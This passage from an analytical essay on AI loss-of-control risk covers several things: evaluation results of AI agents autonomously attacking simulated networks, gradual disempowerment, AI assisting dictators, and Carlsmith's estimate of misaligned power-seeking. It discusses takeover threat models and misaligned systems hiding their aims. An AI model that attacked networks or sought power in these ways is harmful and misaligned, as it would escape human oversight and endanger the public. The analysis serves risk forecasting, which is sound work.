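AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated network, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 runs. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 runs.

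Ten runs are too few to measure either rate well. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the first result and about 26% to 88% for the second, so chance could explain some of the improvement. If both rates are right, the average success rate per step only had to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to double the overall rate from 30% to 60%.

Under the formula for repeated attempts, an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 46% chance of eventually succeeding if r = 0.5 and a 96% chance if r = 0.02. But we can't estimate r from this test, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms had no consequences for the agent. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed (0.95³²), and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%.

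AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. GPT-6 Astra has since taken control of part of a better-protected simulated network in every run it completed, so defences alone may not hold for long. Still, controlling a simulated company for a day is far from controlling a country. AISI also gave Mythos Preview its starting access and told it to attack, so the results measure what an agent can do when directed and provide no evidence that it would choose such a target itself.

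### Routes that need little planning by any one system

So far the agents have had to plan their way to power. People might lose control without any AI system planning to take it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers' pay makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending drives about 70% of it, so companies that ignore what people want tend to lose money. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose their wages and the state can tax AI companies, so companies and the state have less reason to do what people want.

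Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing voters and governments. That would make it harder for people to use one source of influence to protect another, for example by voting for laws that protect their jobs. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

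For this route, an AI system has to do ordinary jobs better or more cheaply than people, but it doesn't have to carry out a secret plan for months. The short planner from the earlier example, which completes 95% of hour-long tasks and 5% of month-long ones, would be quite well suited to replacing office workers, though nearly useless for a coup. Still, the argument depends on AI systems outcompeting people in almost every role, including running companies and governments, and current agents aren't close to that.

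Critics have questioned whether this process would continue undisturbed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios share an assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption. Chin says mass unemployment could cause political instability, and a government facing riots might restrict AI while it still could.

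A slow process also gives people many chances to stop it. Suppose they have a 5% chance each year of reversing the trend. Over 30 years, their chance of success would be 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). This is the argument from repetition applied to people's attempts, and it has the same weakness. If their yearly chance shrinks by a tenth every year as they lose influence, their chance of success over the 30 years is only 38%. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics disagree largely about which of these calculations is more accurate, and there is no good evidence yet on how quickly people would lose the ability to reverse course.

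People can also supply the planning themselves, so partial reliability offers very little protection against a patient user. An AI system may be very good at breaking into computers or writing propaganda but very bad at running a campaign. If it works for a dictator or an intelligence agency, its users can choose the targets, decide when to act and keep the operation secret. Suppose a campaign consists of a hundred tasks that must all succeed, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each one. Working alone, it finishes the campaign 0.6% of the time. If a person notices and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance rises to 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰).

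One person can direct only so many agents, and a larger group of conspirators leaves more traces and includes more people who might talk. Police and intelligence agencies have a better chance of stopping them than of stopping a misaligned AI system that hides its aims. But conspirators could begin before AI systems can plan well, and if a small group gained permanent control, nearly everyone else would still have lost control over their future.

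### Inside the estimate or beside it?

The estimate Carlsmith gets by multiplying the probabilities of his premises covers only misaligned power-seeking, so neither of these routes belongs in it. Gradual disempowerment can happen without misaligned power-seeking, and a system that helps a dictator is doing what its user wants. Carlsmith explicitly excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people and cases in which misalignment leads to catastrophe without power-seeking. The small amount he adds for other power-seeking scenarios doesn't cover these routes either.

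A forecaster who wants the total risk from AI should therefore add the risk from these routes as a separate term. If they have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe at every degree of agency, given that power-seeking hasn't already caused one, the total in the running example rises from 5.04% to 6.94%. For highly agentic systems the risk rises only from 13.3% to 15.0%, but for weakly agentic ones it rises about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2.1%. With a yes-or-no premise, much of this added risk would be in the branch below the cut-off, which is easy to forget.

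The separation isn't perfect, because dependence on AI also makes it easier for misaligned systems to take over. Cotra's route works only if a company, and later a government, has already handed over much of its work to AI. So a forecaster who takes gradual disempowerment seriously should add the separate term for cases without power-seeking, and also raise the probability of disempowerment inside the chain to allow for people having less power left to defend.

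Plain malfunctions are another case. Stix and colleagues expect that people will give AI systems more and more access to important systems, until either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" could cause a loss of control. They think malfunctions might happen even if someone solved alignment. In this case, unreliability creates the danger rather than reducing it. Carlsmith's estimate excludes such failures too.

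### Control is lost by degrees too

The outcome of all this needn't be either safety or disaster. Stix and colleagues place twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm. They then divide loss of control into three degrees:

- A deviation does some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
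- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The Hugging Face attack probably counts as a deviation, since the company ended it within days. A trillion dollars of damage would be bounded loss of control if people could still recover. Permanent disempowerment is harder to classify when people survive it, because it is as persistent as extinction but less severe. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature", so their three degrees can't replace Carlsmith's fifth premise.

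The severity and persistence scales are still useful because partial reliability affects them differently. A single success in many attempts can do severe damage, so unreliable agents can score high on severity. Persistence usually requires continued success against people who are trying to recover, and an agent that makes frequent mistakes should be worst at this. A forecaster could therefore leave the probability of a severe but recoverable event fairly high for moderately agentic systems, and cut the probability of a permanent one much further. The cut should be smaller for harm that lasts without anyone maintaining it, such as deaths from an engineered disease, and for changes that people keep in place because they depend on the machines.
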